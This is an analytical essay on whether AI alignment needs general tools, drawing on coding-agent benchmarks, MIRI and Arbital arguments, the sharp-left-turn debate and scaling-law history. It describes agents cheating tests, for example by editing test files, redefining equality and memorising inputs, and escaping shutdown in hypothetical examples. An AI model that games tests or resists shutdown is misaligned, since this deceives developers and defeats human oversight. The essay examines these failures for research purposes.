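# Does AI alignment need general technical tools that work across situations?

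## What does it mean to say that alignment needs general tools?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, and the research field devoted to that work. Researchers contrast alignment with capabilities, which are what a system can do, regardless of its aims or how people use it. Writing fluent code is a capability, but a program that uses that skill to produce something its user did not want has an alignment problem.

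Some researchers hold that alignment is a broad technical problem of the same kind as building general intelligence. General intelligence is the ability to solve problems across many domains, including ones the system was not built or trained for, and a machine that had it would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI). *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an April 2023 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of advanced AI, describes general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics, although evolution never selected for astrophysics. MIRI's *Groundwork for AGI Safety Engineering* (2014) compares an AGI with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Deep Blue played well from any arrangement of pieces on the board, and an AGI would pursue its goals equally well in any surroundings.

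The argument for general tools is that a system that can work almost anywhere needs alignment methods that also work almost anywhere. A general tool is a method of analysis or engineering that keeps working on tasks, models or levels of capability other than those its makers developed it on. Researchers use analysis tools to find out what a system will do or is trying to do, and engineering tools to make it behave as intended or pursue the intended goals. A case-by-case fix, by contrast, corrects one known failure in one known setting.

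### A coding agent that edits its tests

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and revises software with little supervision. Developers usually give it a description of the task and a set of automated tests, short programs that check whether the code returns the right answers. The developer wants working software, and the tests are a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for that goal. When a test fails, the agent can repair the code, or it can edit the test until it passes. Researchers call editing the test "reward hacking". It is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the real goal once something optimises the proxy strongly.

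*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents do this. It took tasks from two public coding benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written specification, for instance by changing one expected answer from 2 to 3. Solutions that followed the specification would fail, so an agent could pass only by cheating. The instructions told agents to follow the specification over the tests and not to modify the tests. With one expected answer altered, GPT-5, the most capable model in the study, still passed 76% of the tasks built from real software repositories and 2.9% of the simpler tasks, which each involved a single function.

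Making the test files read-only stops an agent from editing them and lets it do its legitimate work about as well as before. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it didn't prevent three other tricks that Zhong and colleagues found. An agent could still redefine the equality operator so that every comparison came out true, count how often a test had called a function and vary the answer accordingly, or write code that recognised a particular test and returned the value needed to pass it. Hiding the tests altogether brought successful cheating close to zero, but the agents then did worse on the original tasks.

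There may be more than four tricks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for each feature, and kept hidden a second set of tests that used the same features in combination. It then measured the gap between the share of visible tests a program passed and the share of hidden tests it passed. Every model tried could pass nearly all the visible tests. One agent, asked for a compiler, wrote a 2,900-line lookup table that memorised the test inputs, which doesn't require tampering with any test file. The gap doesn't measure only cheating, since an agent that honestly built parts that don't work together would also have one. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero.

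Developers can also keep extending the list of forbidden tricks. The Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, describes doing this in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Before training, the team removed later changes from the repository histories, where the agent might have found the answer, and blocked network access for tasks that did not need it. The agent still looked up existing solutions in about 4% of its attempts, and 72% of those attempts passed the tests, compared with 60% of all attempts. The team then added a monitor that checked each attempt against a list of known shortcuts and cut the reward when it found one. After each stretch of training, a reviewing model looked for new shortcuts and added the recurring ones to the list. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed using a listed shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share that passed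 without one rose from 40% to 61%.

That is a large improvement, but the team used the monitor itself to identify shortcuts, so any trick missing from its list would have been counted as clean. The Qwen Team concluded that no fixed reward stays effective as the agent grows more capable and that developers must keep rebuilding their checks.

A general remedy would have to do more than the read-only setting or any one version of the list. It would have to work against all four known tricks and against shortcuts that no reviewer has seen yet, including in agents from other developers and in more capable successors. It would also have to work on tasks that come without tests, such as writing a research report, where the proxy might be a reader's approval. Hiding the tests damaged honest work, and a general remedy would have to avoid that.

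### The argument in five premises

The case for general tools is easier to examine as a series of separate claims:

1. A generally intelligent system will act in situations that its designers did not foresee.
2. Designers therefore cannot make it safe by checking or fixing situations one at a time.
3. They need tools that transfer, that is, tools that still work outside the conditions in which someone developed them.
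4. General intelligence was a problem of the same breadth, and researchers needed decades to make headway on it.
5. Alignment research has so far produced far less.

Several of these premises appear in MIRI's writings. In 2014 MIRI argued that users of a general system will have reasons to use it in more and more environments, which makes valid tests and specifications hard to write. The 2023 essay sharpened the first premise by arguing that if people want the system to do new science, almost everything they want from it lies outside what it encountered in training. Its author also bluntly stated the fifth premise, seeing little improvement over the previous ten years in the understanding of how to do alignment.

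The first three premises concern what alignment requires, and the last two concern how far the field is from having it. A reader can accept either group without the other, because the last two rest on a historical comparison that might be wrong even if the requirement is real. The step from the second premise to the third also needs its own defence. Even if no list of fixes is ever complete, it might still be enough to add fixes faster than serious failures occur, which is roughly what the Qwen Team proposes for coding agents.

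Opinion on the fifth premise has shifted since 2023. *No, alignment isn’t solved*, a 2026 news article in Transformer, reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer's own view is that some of the biggest problems remain far from solved. These judgements are relevant to whether present methods will suffice, but they don't settle whether those methods are general, because a collection of narrow methods might turn out to be adequate.

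### Four kinds of transfer

The third premise depends on the word "transfer", which has at least four meanings. A method can transfer in one sense but not in another.

Transfer to new tasks is the easiest kind of generality to test. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) divides it into transfer to fresh scenarios from the same benchmark, to a different dataset, and to a different format, as when a defence against hostile instructions hidden in a text has to work for an agent that uses tools. The paper also requires the new test to probe the same mechanism as the old one, because one failure can have several mechanisms and a fix for one may not transfer to another. That is a fair way to grade a particular fix, but it is a weaker standard than the third premise requires. Under it, read-only test files can pass even if they don't stop an agent that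 recognises individual tests.

Zhong and colleagues found that methods for preventing and detecting cheating worked less well on repository tasks than on single-function problems. On single-function problems with contradictory tests, a strictly worded prompt telling the agent to stop and report any faulty test cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. A similar change of wording on the repository tasks cut it only from 66% to 54%. Language models that read the agents' transcripts caught 86–89% of the cheating on the single-function problems, but only 42–65% on the repository tasks.

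Whether a tool transfers to new models is a separate question, since two models of similar ability may behave differently. When Zhong and colleagues let agents abandon a task and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the repository tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Read-only files had worked particularly well with Opus, so neither remedy was clearly more general.

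Transfer to more capable systems is harder to establish, because those systems may not exist yet. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than humans, whose misbehaviour people can usually recognise. Success on these models is evidence that a method works, but that evidence is weakest for the systems that cause the most concern.

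The last kind runs from training to deployment. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those it meets later. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) ask that a system often perform well in the new situations and detect when it is performing badly. Their example is a cleaning robot that learned its methods on factory floors and then uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

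Language models undergo a similar shift when developers turn a chatbot into an agent by giving it tools and letting it act in a loop. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard training on human feedback aligned a misaligned model in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks. According to the same paper, it is unclear how large this difference is in general.

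Distribution shift and the proxy problem overlap. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines a learning proxy as a loss function (the score that training tries to reduce) together with a data distribution. Even a perfect loss function can therefore be part of a poor proxy if training applies it to the wrong situations. The paper suggests testing systems on proxies held back from training, as well as on held-back examples of the proxies used in training. For the coding agent, this would mean judging its work by a quite different measure of good software, in addition to running more of the usual tests.

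### Two early statements

People wanted general methods before there were coding agents. In a text from August 2014, MIRI divided early safety research into two kinds. Verification-directed research aims to develop tools that raise confidence that a complex system matches its specification. MIRI's examples included methods for making AI systems easier to inspect and extensions of formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. In requirements-directed research, researchers ask what people would want from an AGI and which classes of agent could most easily deliver it. They then build simplified models with the desired features and look for what goes wrong. One such feature was a guarantee that a program able to rewrite itself would stay stable.

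MIRI expected both requirements-directed research and verification research to apply to many kinds of software. Requirements-directed research studies abstract mathematical models of agents, so its results should not depend on how an agent is built. MIRI thought verification tools would be valuable to the extent that they were flexible enough for future programs far more complex and changeable than those of 2014. This division roughly matches the one between engineering and analysis tools, except that requirements-directed research starts a step earlier, with deciding what to engineer. MIRI put most of its own effort into requirements-directed research, partly because it found the area less crowded.

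Amodei and colleagues came to a related conclusion from the machine-learning side in 2016, without relying on arguments about superintelligence, which they thought unnecessary and often too speculative. They agreed that ad hoc fixes and case-by-case rules had handled many of the safety problems of the day. A robot helicopter, for example, can have a hard-coded manoeuvre for when it comes too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know what they are. But they thought fully autonomous systems would need "a unified approach".

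Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016 that a designer can penalise a robot for knocking over a vase, but cannot list every object it should leave alone. Since knocking over furniture is bad in many jobs, they suggested that a system might learn a general lesson about side effects across tasks and apply it to new ones. They also attributed reward hacking more to general causes than to individual designers' mistakes. They proposed ten preliminary ideas for addressing it, but said a full solution seemed very difficult. They did not expect general methods to replace extensive testing or attention to the particular failures of each system.

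### How strong the claim is

People who say that alignment needs general tools may mean any of three things. The mildest is that such tools help, because they save developers from solving the same problem again for each product and may catch some failures that nobody predicted. Someone who expects case-by-case fixes to be enough can agree with this.

A stronger version of the claim is that general tools become necessary once humans cannot check the work. Fixing problems case by case depends on somebody noticing them, and nobody does if the output is too long or too difficult to judge. This is already partly true of software. Zhao and colleagues observe that agents can produce more code than any developer can meaningfully review, which leaves the test suite as the only check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises the same concern about handing alignment research over to AI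 agents. Much of that research consists of judgements that are hard to supervise, such as what a large number of related experiments implies about a system's safety. The two leading ways to train agents for this work are to train them on easier tasks and rely on the lessons carrying over, or to break hard tasks into parts that people can evaluate. The paper finds unresolved problems in both.

The strongest version of this claim is that a foundational theory has to come first. MIRI took this position in 2014, arguing that an intelligent but inhuman agent is a new kind of safety problem, and that researchers would need basic theory about such agents before they could predict or plan for them. MIRI described mathematical models of ideal reasoning as "plausibly necessary" for safety, and said that even a formal proof would only be strong probabilistic evidence, because its assumptions might be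 false. Twelve years later, *Alignment via Generalization* makes a more limited claim, that alignment is difficult partly because there is no general theory connecting success on a proxy with success at the intended goal. This is a reason to want such a theory, but it doesn't show that other work must wait for it.

The same evidence can support one of these versions and count against another. If a practical method with no deep theory behind it kept coding agents honest on unfamiliar tasks through several generations of more capable models, that would be evidence for general tools and against the claim that theory has to come first.

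## Why might fixing one situation at a time not be enough?

Engineers usually make a machine safe by thinking through what could happen to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this method stops working for a general intelligence. They start with machines for which it works. The engineers of a nuclear reactor consider events such as a failed valve, a failed computer or a rising core temperature, and design the reactor so that none becomes a catastrophe. The designer of a toaster thinks about bread and how it reacts to the heating element. Nothing inside the toaster represents its purpose, which exists only in the designer's mind. Cloth put in the toaster may catch fire, because the designer planned for bread.

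The programmers of Deep Blue could not handle chess one position at a time, because they would have had to store a good move for every position the program might meet. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call the number of positions unmanageably large. Each of the board's 64 squares is either empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece (six for each side), so there are at most 13⁶⁴ arrangements, or about 2 × 10⁷¹. Most of these break the rules of chess, for instance by including several white kings. But even if only one arrangement in 10³⁰ were legal, about 2 × 10⁴¹ would be left, and entering a billion of them every second would take about 6 × 10²⁴ years.

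Such a table would also have played badly. The programmers were weaker players than Garry Kasparov, the world champion, so a program limited to the moves they thought best could not have beaten him. They gave up the ability to predict single moves, such as Deep Blue's reply to a particular attack on its king. In exchange, they had good grounds for confidence that its moves would lead towards positions that the rules count as wins.

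A general system would have to act safely in thousands of contexts, including some that no human has encountered. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare this with the millions of different things people do to get food, which can be described briefly only by their aim. Designers would similarly have to specify good behaviour by its consequences, such as not harming humans. This works only if the system itself predicts the consequences of its actions.

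Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that because nobody can verify an AI system's behaviour in every context, people must verify what the system is trying to do before they can promise that it is safe. Without that verification, the designers would resemble an engineer who promises that an aeroplane is safe but has no idea how it will fly. Bostrom and Yudkowsky add that the verification must be trustworthy, meaning that it never passes an unsafe system. A procedure like that would be a general analysis tool.

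The argument shows that a complete list of cases is impossible, but engineers seldom depend on complete lists. They test a sample of situations and draw conclusions about the rest. This is reasonable when the later situations resemble the sample, so the argument needs the further premise that a general system will keep meeting situations that don't. Deep Blue is also a more favourable case than it looks. The rules of chess define a win exactly, and the programmers could put that definition into the program. Nobody has an equally exact definition of "not harmful", or even of "working software". (John Wentworth's term for a definition that would hold up under strong optimisation is a "True Name".)

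### Blocking one route at a time

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the former reference website Arbital, where Yudkowsky and others explained problems in alignment, gives a reason to doubt that each fix would remove much of the danger. Without that, an incomplete list of fixes would be less useful. If a system picks whichever option scores best on some criterion, and designers penalise an option they dislike, the system moves to the next best. That option is often very similar, because whatever made the first one score well tends to make similar options score well too.

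Suppose the coding agent earns 1 point if all the tests pass and loses points for effort: 0.5 for repairing the code, 0.1 for editing the failing test, 0.2 for redefining the equality operator, and 0.3 for writing code that recognises individual tests. The agent edits the test and scores 0.9. The developers then subtract a full point for editing tests, so redefining equality becomes the best option, at 0.8. When they penalise that too, the agent writes code that recognises the tests and scores 0.7. After a third penalty, honest repair scores highest, at 0.5, and the developers might reasonably think they have finished. But if a more capable successor discovers a new shortcut that loses only 0.4 for effort, it will score 0.6 by cheating.

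Arbital has a longer version, about an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. With more computing power it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. Its next plans are, in turn, to use cocaine, to invent a drug that isn't on the banned list, to pay humans to administer heroin, and to advertise heroin for voluntary use. The programmers block each plan, and the AI goes back to taking out the garbage. Eventually it becomes so capable that they can't edit it against its will, and it considers altering human brains to produce the opiates themselves. After several of the patches, its behaviour looks fine until it becomes able to think of something new.

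Arbital predicts this pattern only when a system is searching for ways to satisfy a criterion, the domain is too rich for people to check every alternative, and people lack an exact definition of what they want. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich enough, because its nine squares, each with three possible states, allow at most 19,683 arrangements, and a programmer can examine them all. Chess is rich enough, but it has an exact definition of winning. Software development meets all three conditions when an agent is trying to pass tests.

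The evidence from coding agents fits part of this account. Zhong and colleagues found that read-only test files left three other tricks open. The Qwen Team's growing list of forbidden shortcuts worked better, and more attempts passed without using a listed shortcut. This resembles the made-up example after the third penalty, when honest work has become the best option the agent knows. The Qwen Team's figures cannot show whether honest work would stay the best option for a much more capable agent.

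One commenter on the Arbital page accepted the reasoning but saw it as an objection to a particular design. He doubted that anyone would build a system to maximise some explicit quantity minus an ad hoc penalty, because that design looks doomed from the start. He expected reasonable people to look for systems that don't maximise an explicitly defined goal at all. The reply was that those systems would probably turn out to maximise something too, once someone worked out their design in more detail. The Qwen Team's method is fairly close to the design the commenter thought unlikely, since it cuts the reward for each shortcut on a list. But the penalty applies during training, and it is not clear that the finished agent goes on maximising the same quantity.

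Arbital's *Patch resistance* names the wider class of problems in which simple fixes make the difficulty reappear elsewhere. Some of these problems arise because a strategy is useful for almost any goal. For example, avoiding shutdown is useful because a system that is switched off can achieve very little. Suppose programmers write a shutdown function and the AI deletes it. They penalise deletion, and the AI writes a function that restarts it after each shutdown. They penalise running after a shutdown, and the AI builds another program to carry on its work while it is off.

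Other problems resist patches because what people want is complicated. Arbital compares this with an earlier period in AI research, when programmers wanted a system to infer that a ringing burglar alarm probably means a burglar, unless there has been an earthquake, which can also set it off. When they used formal logic, they had to keep adding special rules for exceptions. Causal models, which represent how burglars and earthquakes each affect the alarm, later gave the right inferences compactly. So a problem that resists patches may still be solvable with the right general tool.

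A system that can prove several very hard theorems can probably prove others without new programming, because mathematical skills share a common core. Arbital's page argues that human values are less likely to have such a core. On this view, values have many independent parts, and getting one right does little to get the others right. The page therefore recommends looking for a set of safety properties that have simple cores and would together be enough. It also warns that anything developers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher one.

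### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Nate Soares, also of MIRI, centred an argument on that last warning. He predicted that at some point an AI system will start to work well far outside its training, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but that its alignment will not carry over as its skills do. He calls this the "sharp left turn". It does not depend on a system rewriting itself, and he notes that humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

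In Soares's illustration, a fictional team called OpenMind trains a system in many games and simulations. The system follows objectives described in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions well. The team decides that alignment was easy. Then the system's abilities extend well beyond its training. Its learned habits of accurate thinking still work, but it is no longer willing to be shut down.

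Soares expects this difference because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and plan well. Those lessons have a simple common structure, much as the laws of arithmetic explain any number of facts about counting apples, so almost any demanding training pushes a system towards them. But they don't determine what goals the system uses them for. Soares sees nothing similar that pushes its goals towards the ones its designers intended, and he thinks a system good at planning will find reasons to get around its training to accept shutdown.

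In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of difficulties on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky attributes the difference to feedback. When a system has a wrong belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", and training can correct the error. Training doesn't correct a slightly wrong goal if the system still scores well on every training case. For example, a coding agent's program will crash if the agent is mistaken about what a library function returns, but if the agent aims to pass the tests when the developer wanted working software, the tests still pass. People can supply the missing feedback by rating the agent's work, but Yudkowsky points out that human raters make systematic errors, which a system can learn to exploit.

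Both of them appeal to human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives. It gave people hunger and sexual desire, which helped their ancestors pass on their genes. When people later became able to reason about genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal. They invented contraception and went to the Moon, which no ancestor's survival had depended on. Yudkowsky treats human evolution as the only known case of an optimisation process producing a general intelligence.

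Soares's claim is about what a system will pursue, and he accepts that it may know very well what people want. He said in advance that correct answers to moral questions would be weak evidence against his view. He thinks the problem is within human ability, comparable to other scientific fields that people have mastered, and is pessimistic mainly because he thinks hardly anyone is working on this part of it.

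### The case that alignment generalises further

Beren Millidge takes the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), arguing that an AI's alignment will likely carry over to new situations better than its capabilities will. His main reason is that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one, and many more people can criticise a film than make one. Young children know what they want, and can tell when they aren't getting it, long before they are any good at getting it.

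Millidge sees the same pattern in machine learning. When developers train a language model on human feedback, they use a reward model, which scores the language model's outputs. The reward model is often only a small network, or even a single layer, added on top of a large model, and it works well with little effort. He takes this as evidence that the large model has already learned most of what it needs to judge by human standards. People write about their values constantly, so a model trained on their text has plenty of examples. A model that judges outcomes can also be cautious by counting unfamiliar ones as bad, while an agent trying to get something done has no equally simple rule.

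This is good evidence against the idea that capable systems will fail to understand human values, which is how Millidge frames his conclusion. It is weaker evidence about what they will pursue. Millidge says he does not fully understand how to instil values in an agent that acts from both learned habits and explicit planning. He also concedes that a reward model may have flaws that an agent can find by optimising directly against it, especially if the agent is more powerful than the reward model, which he says is typical of current systems. This is Goodhart's law again, and it is the situation that worries Soares and Yudkowsky.

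The comparison with proofs is also of limited help, because a formal proof contains everything needed to check it, while whether an action was good may depend on effects that appear much later and somewhere else. Yudkowsky argues that people will be unable to tell from a highly capable system's output whether its consequences will be good. Even in software, judging gets harder as the tasks do. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried missed far more of the cheating on repository tasks than on single-function problems. Caution has a drawback too, because a judge that rejects everything unfamiliar would reject much of the new science that people want from an AGI.

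### Is evolution a guide to AI?

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the analogy, arguing that human abilities took off for a reason that doesn't apply to AI training. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it has learned is lost when it dies, and only small genetic changes reach the next generation. Humans got around this by passing on knowledge through culture.

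Pope estimates that if a brain makes two updates a second for a generation of 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion of them while evolution makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. AI developers have no comparable amount of lost learning to recover, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model. Pope argues that to repeat what happened in evolution, they would have to build a learning process inside the training process, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer one, and leave it unsupervised.

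He allows that AI progress could still become very fast, either because AI systems contribute to AI research or because they gather useful new data. Both routes seem less abrupt to him than the rise of human culture, and easier to study by experiment beforehand. He also expects the gains to be less general, because human abilities became broad over a long period in which people had a growing range of things to learn from. He expects most alignment techniques to carry over in either case.

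Steven Byrnes replies in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of both sides. He agrees that evolution is not a great analogy for AI training, but thinks Pope explains only part of human progress, which is that people generate and share ideas. People also select the ideas that make sense and build on them without any obvious limit. Byrnes points out that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without receiving any new data. An AI system that could do the same in every field would go far beyond its training. It would also create its own distribution shift by inventing new options, as humans did with contraception.

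Byrnes thought that the publicly available models of the time did not have this combination to any significant degree. He was writing when OpenAI's o1 was recent, so his judgement is weak evidence about current systems. His general point still limits Pope's argument. If AI systems can improve their own knowledge by reasoning, counting experiments and training runs will underestimate how far they might move from the conditions in which people aligned them.

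Pope's argument weakens the case for a sudden jump, and a slower change would give developers more chances to notice problems. But the argument about feedback doesn't depend on evolution or how fast the change happens. For example, a coding agent whose goal is to make its tests pass gets no error message when they pass, however gradually it became capable.

### What would tell the two sides apart

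Pope rejects the premise that capabilities will spread suddenly across many fields. Millidge rejects the premise that nothing pushes a system towards human values, since he thinks a system that learns from human text needs little extra training to understand them. Soares and Yudkowsky deny that a system will act well just because it judges well. Byrnes, who ends up mostly pessimistic, attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will work under human supervision.

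*To determine alignment difficulty, we need to know the absolute difficulty of alignment generalization* accepts that capabilities generalise further than alignment, but argues that this alone doesn't make alignment extremely hard. We also need to know how hard it is to build a system that robustly wants to stay aligned as it gains power. The essay's author leans towards thinking this is extremely difficult, but admits to having no strong argument for it. A commenter suggested that starting with goals that are close to right might be enough, because a capable system has reason to protect its existing goals and repair its own weaknesses. Greater capability could then make its alignment more secure, though the same process would also protect goals that were wrong.

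An experiment could test these views by measuring skill, understanding and behaviour separately. Researchers could train a series of increasingly capable coding agents to work honestly on one type of task, then give them unfamiliar tasks where some new shortcut would be rewarded. They would record whether each agent could do the work, whether it could say what the user wanted, and whether it did what the user wanted. The result would favour Soares if skill and understanding carried over to the new tasks while honesty declined, with a larger decline in the more capable agents. It would favour Millidge if honesty carried over at least as well as skill. To address Byrnes's point, the researchers would also have to let some agents learn for long periods without human correction.

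Existing results measure only parts of this. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an early negative result. Training a model on aligned rather than misaligned documents affected its behaviour in situations close to the training data, but made no substantial difference in more realistic chat and agent tests. On the other hand, Zhao and colleagues found that stronger coding agents had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though this could equally be due to better engineering or better aims.

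Soares says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing systems pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he cannot say in advance what those thresholds are. He also acknowledges that most of the early warning he expects has already appeared, so people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. Yudkowsky adds that some failures, such as a system deliberately looking more aligned than it is, may not occur in weaker systems. If they are right, a growing gap between skill and honesty in present models would be strong evidence for their view, but the absence of such a gap would be much weaker evidence against it.

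## Did progress towards general intelligence come from general tools?

The fourth premise compares alignment with general intelligence, an equally broad problem that researchers have worked on for decades. The comparison supports the case for general tools only if general tools produced the progress towards general intelligence. Such tools could be theories or methods. A general theory explains what intelligence is, or why some systems have it, in terms that hold for any system. A general method is a procedure that works on many kinds of problem, whether or not anyone can explain why. Capabilities research has had both, but the methods contributed far more.

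### A theory of intelligence in general

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. An environment, μ, returns an observation and a reward after each action. The goal is part of the environment, so chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are two different environments. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Υ, the agent's universal intelligence, is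 the weighted sum of its expected total rewards across all environments in E.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit needed to describe an environment, so simple environments count most. One that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of 1/1,048,576. Deep Blue scores very low because chess has a small weight and the machine gets little reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial program that keeps statistics on which actions have led to reward after which observations.

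Nobody can calculate Υ, because finding K(μ) would require running every shorter program to rule it out. Some programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent with the highest possible score, is uncomputable for the same reason. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

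Legg and Hutter accept this drawback. They point out that if mathematicians defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. The same problem arises with the coding agent and its visible tests. But their definition of intelligence deliberately leaves open how an agent works, so it gives an engineer little to build with. Today's systems came from training neural networks on large amounts of data. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about theory, but they say that people still train these networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice.

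### Methods that carried over

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations containing adjustable numbers, called parameters. Backpropagation starts from the error at the end of the chain and works backwards, using calculus to find how a small change in each parameter would alter that error. Training then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a network has one parameter, w, and predicts 2w when the right answer is 6. If w is 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error is −16, so with a step size of 0.05, w rises by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, to 1.8. The prediction becomes 3.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76.

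The same procedure works for pictures, speech and text, because it needs only an error to reduce and calculations whose slopes it can compute. The calculus is exact, but it doesn't explain why the trained network works on examples that weren't in its training data. Simon and colleagues note that deep networks train and generalise better than classical learning theory can guarantee or explain.

The transformer, a network design from 2017, is general in a similar way. Each position in a sequence takes in a weighted mixture of information from other positions, and the network computes the weights afresh for every input. By 2021 the transformer was the standard design for sequences and was spreading to images. Researchers had proposed many improvements, but the main applications still used something close to the original. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*,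 Narang and colleagues (2021) tried more than 40 of these improvements in one codebase and found that most didn't help. They suspected that many worked only in their original settings.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications. At 1.2 billion parameters, only two raised the average score on 12 benchmarks by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple comparisons. One of the two failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. Every modification used the same training settings, so some might do better with tuning. Even so, capabilities research has evidently produced many narrow improvements of its own. A history that mentions only the tools that lasted, such as backpropagation and the transformer, makes the field look better at finding general tools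 than it was.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is closer to an analysis tool. It predicts how a model's loss will fall as developers add parameters and data. For a language model, the loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

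L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. They reconstructed much of the data from a published chart and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

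Hoffmann's team tested its law by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its predicted loss is 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or about 1.97. Gopher, an earlier model trained with a similar amount of computing power, had 280 billion parameters and used 300 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.8172 + 0.0503 + 0.1321, or about 2.00. In practice, Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Ten times as much computing power, divided evenly between size and data, would lower Chinchilla's predicted loss only to about 1.92. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes such modest gains to the law's small exponents.

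Developers reached this law by correcting mistakes. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of a tenfold increase in computing budget on size, making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They said the results differed partly because Kaplan and colleagues had used one fixed training schedule for every model, which made shorter runs look worse than they were.

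Researchers were still using the formula in 2025 and 2026, including for designs it wasn't developed on. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found similar exponents for models that generate text by refining many tokens together, but the best balance between model size and training data required 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Chinchilla's rule suggests. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) fitted a law to networks whose units communicate in pulses. For a model trained with ten times the computing power of the largest in the fit, the law predicted a loss of 2.74, and the measured loss was 2.76. The form of the law seems to transfer well, though researchers have to fit new constants each time.

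Longer extrapolations are much less reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) extended curves from four published sets of training results to 300 times the largest computing power used. Curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit gave estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of that spread came from imperfect fitting, but on artificial data even nearly optimal fits diverged widely. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), the formula also lacks theoretical support, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists as an open question the conditions under which scaling laws break down.

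Developers also deliberately depart from Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio minimises loss only for a fixed training budget, and that a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

### The bitter lesson

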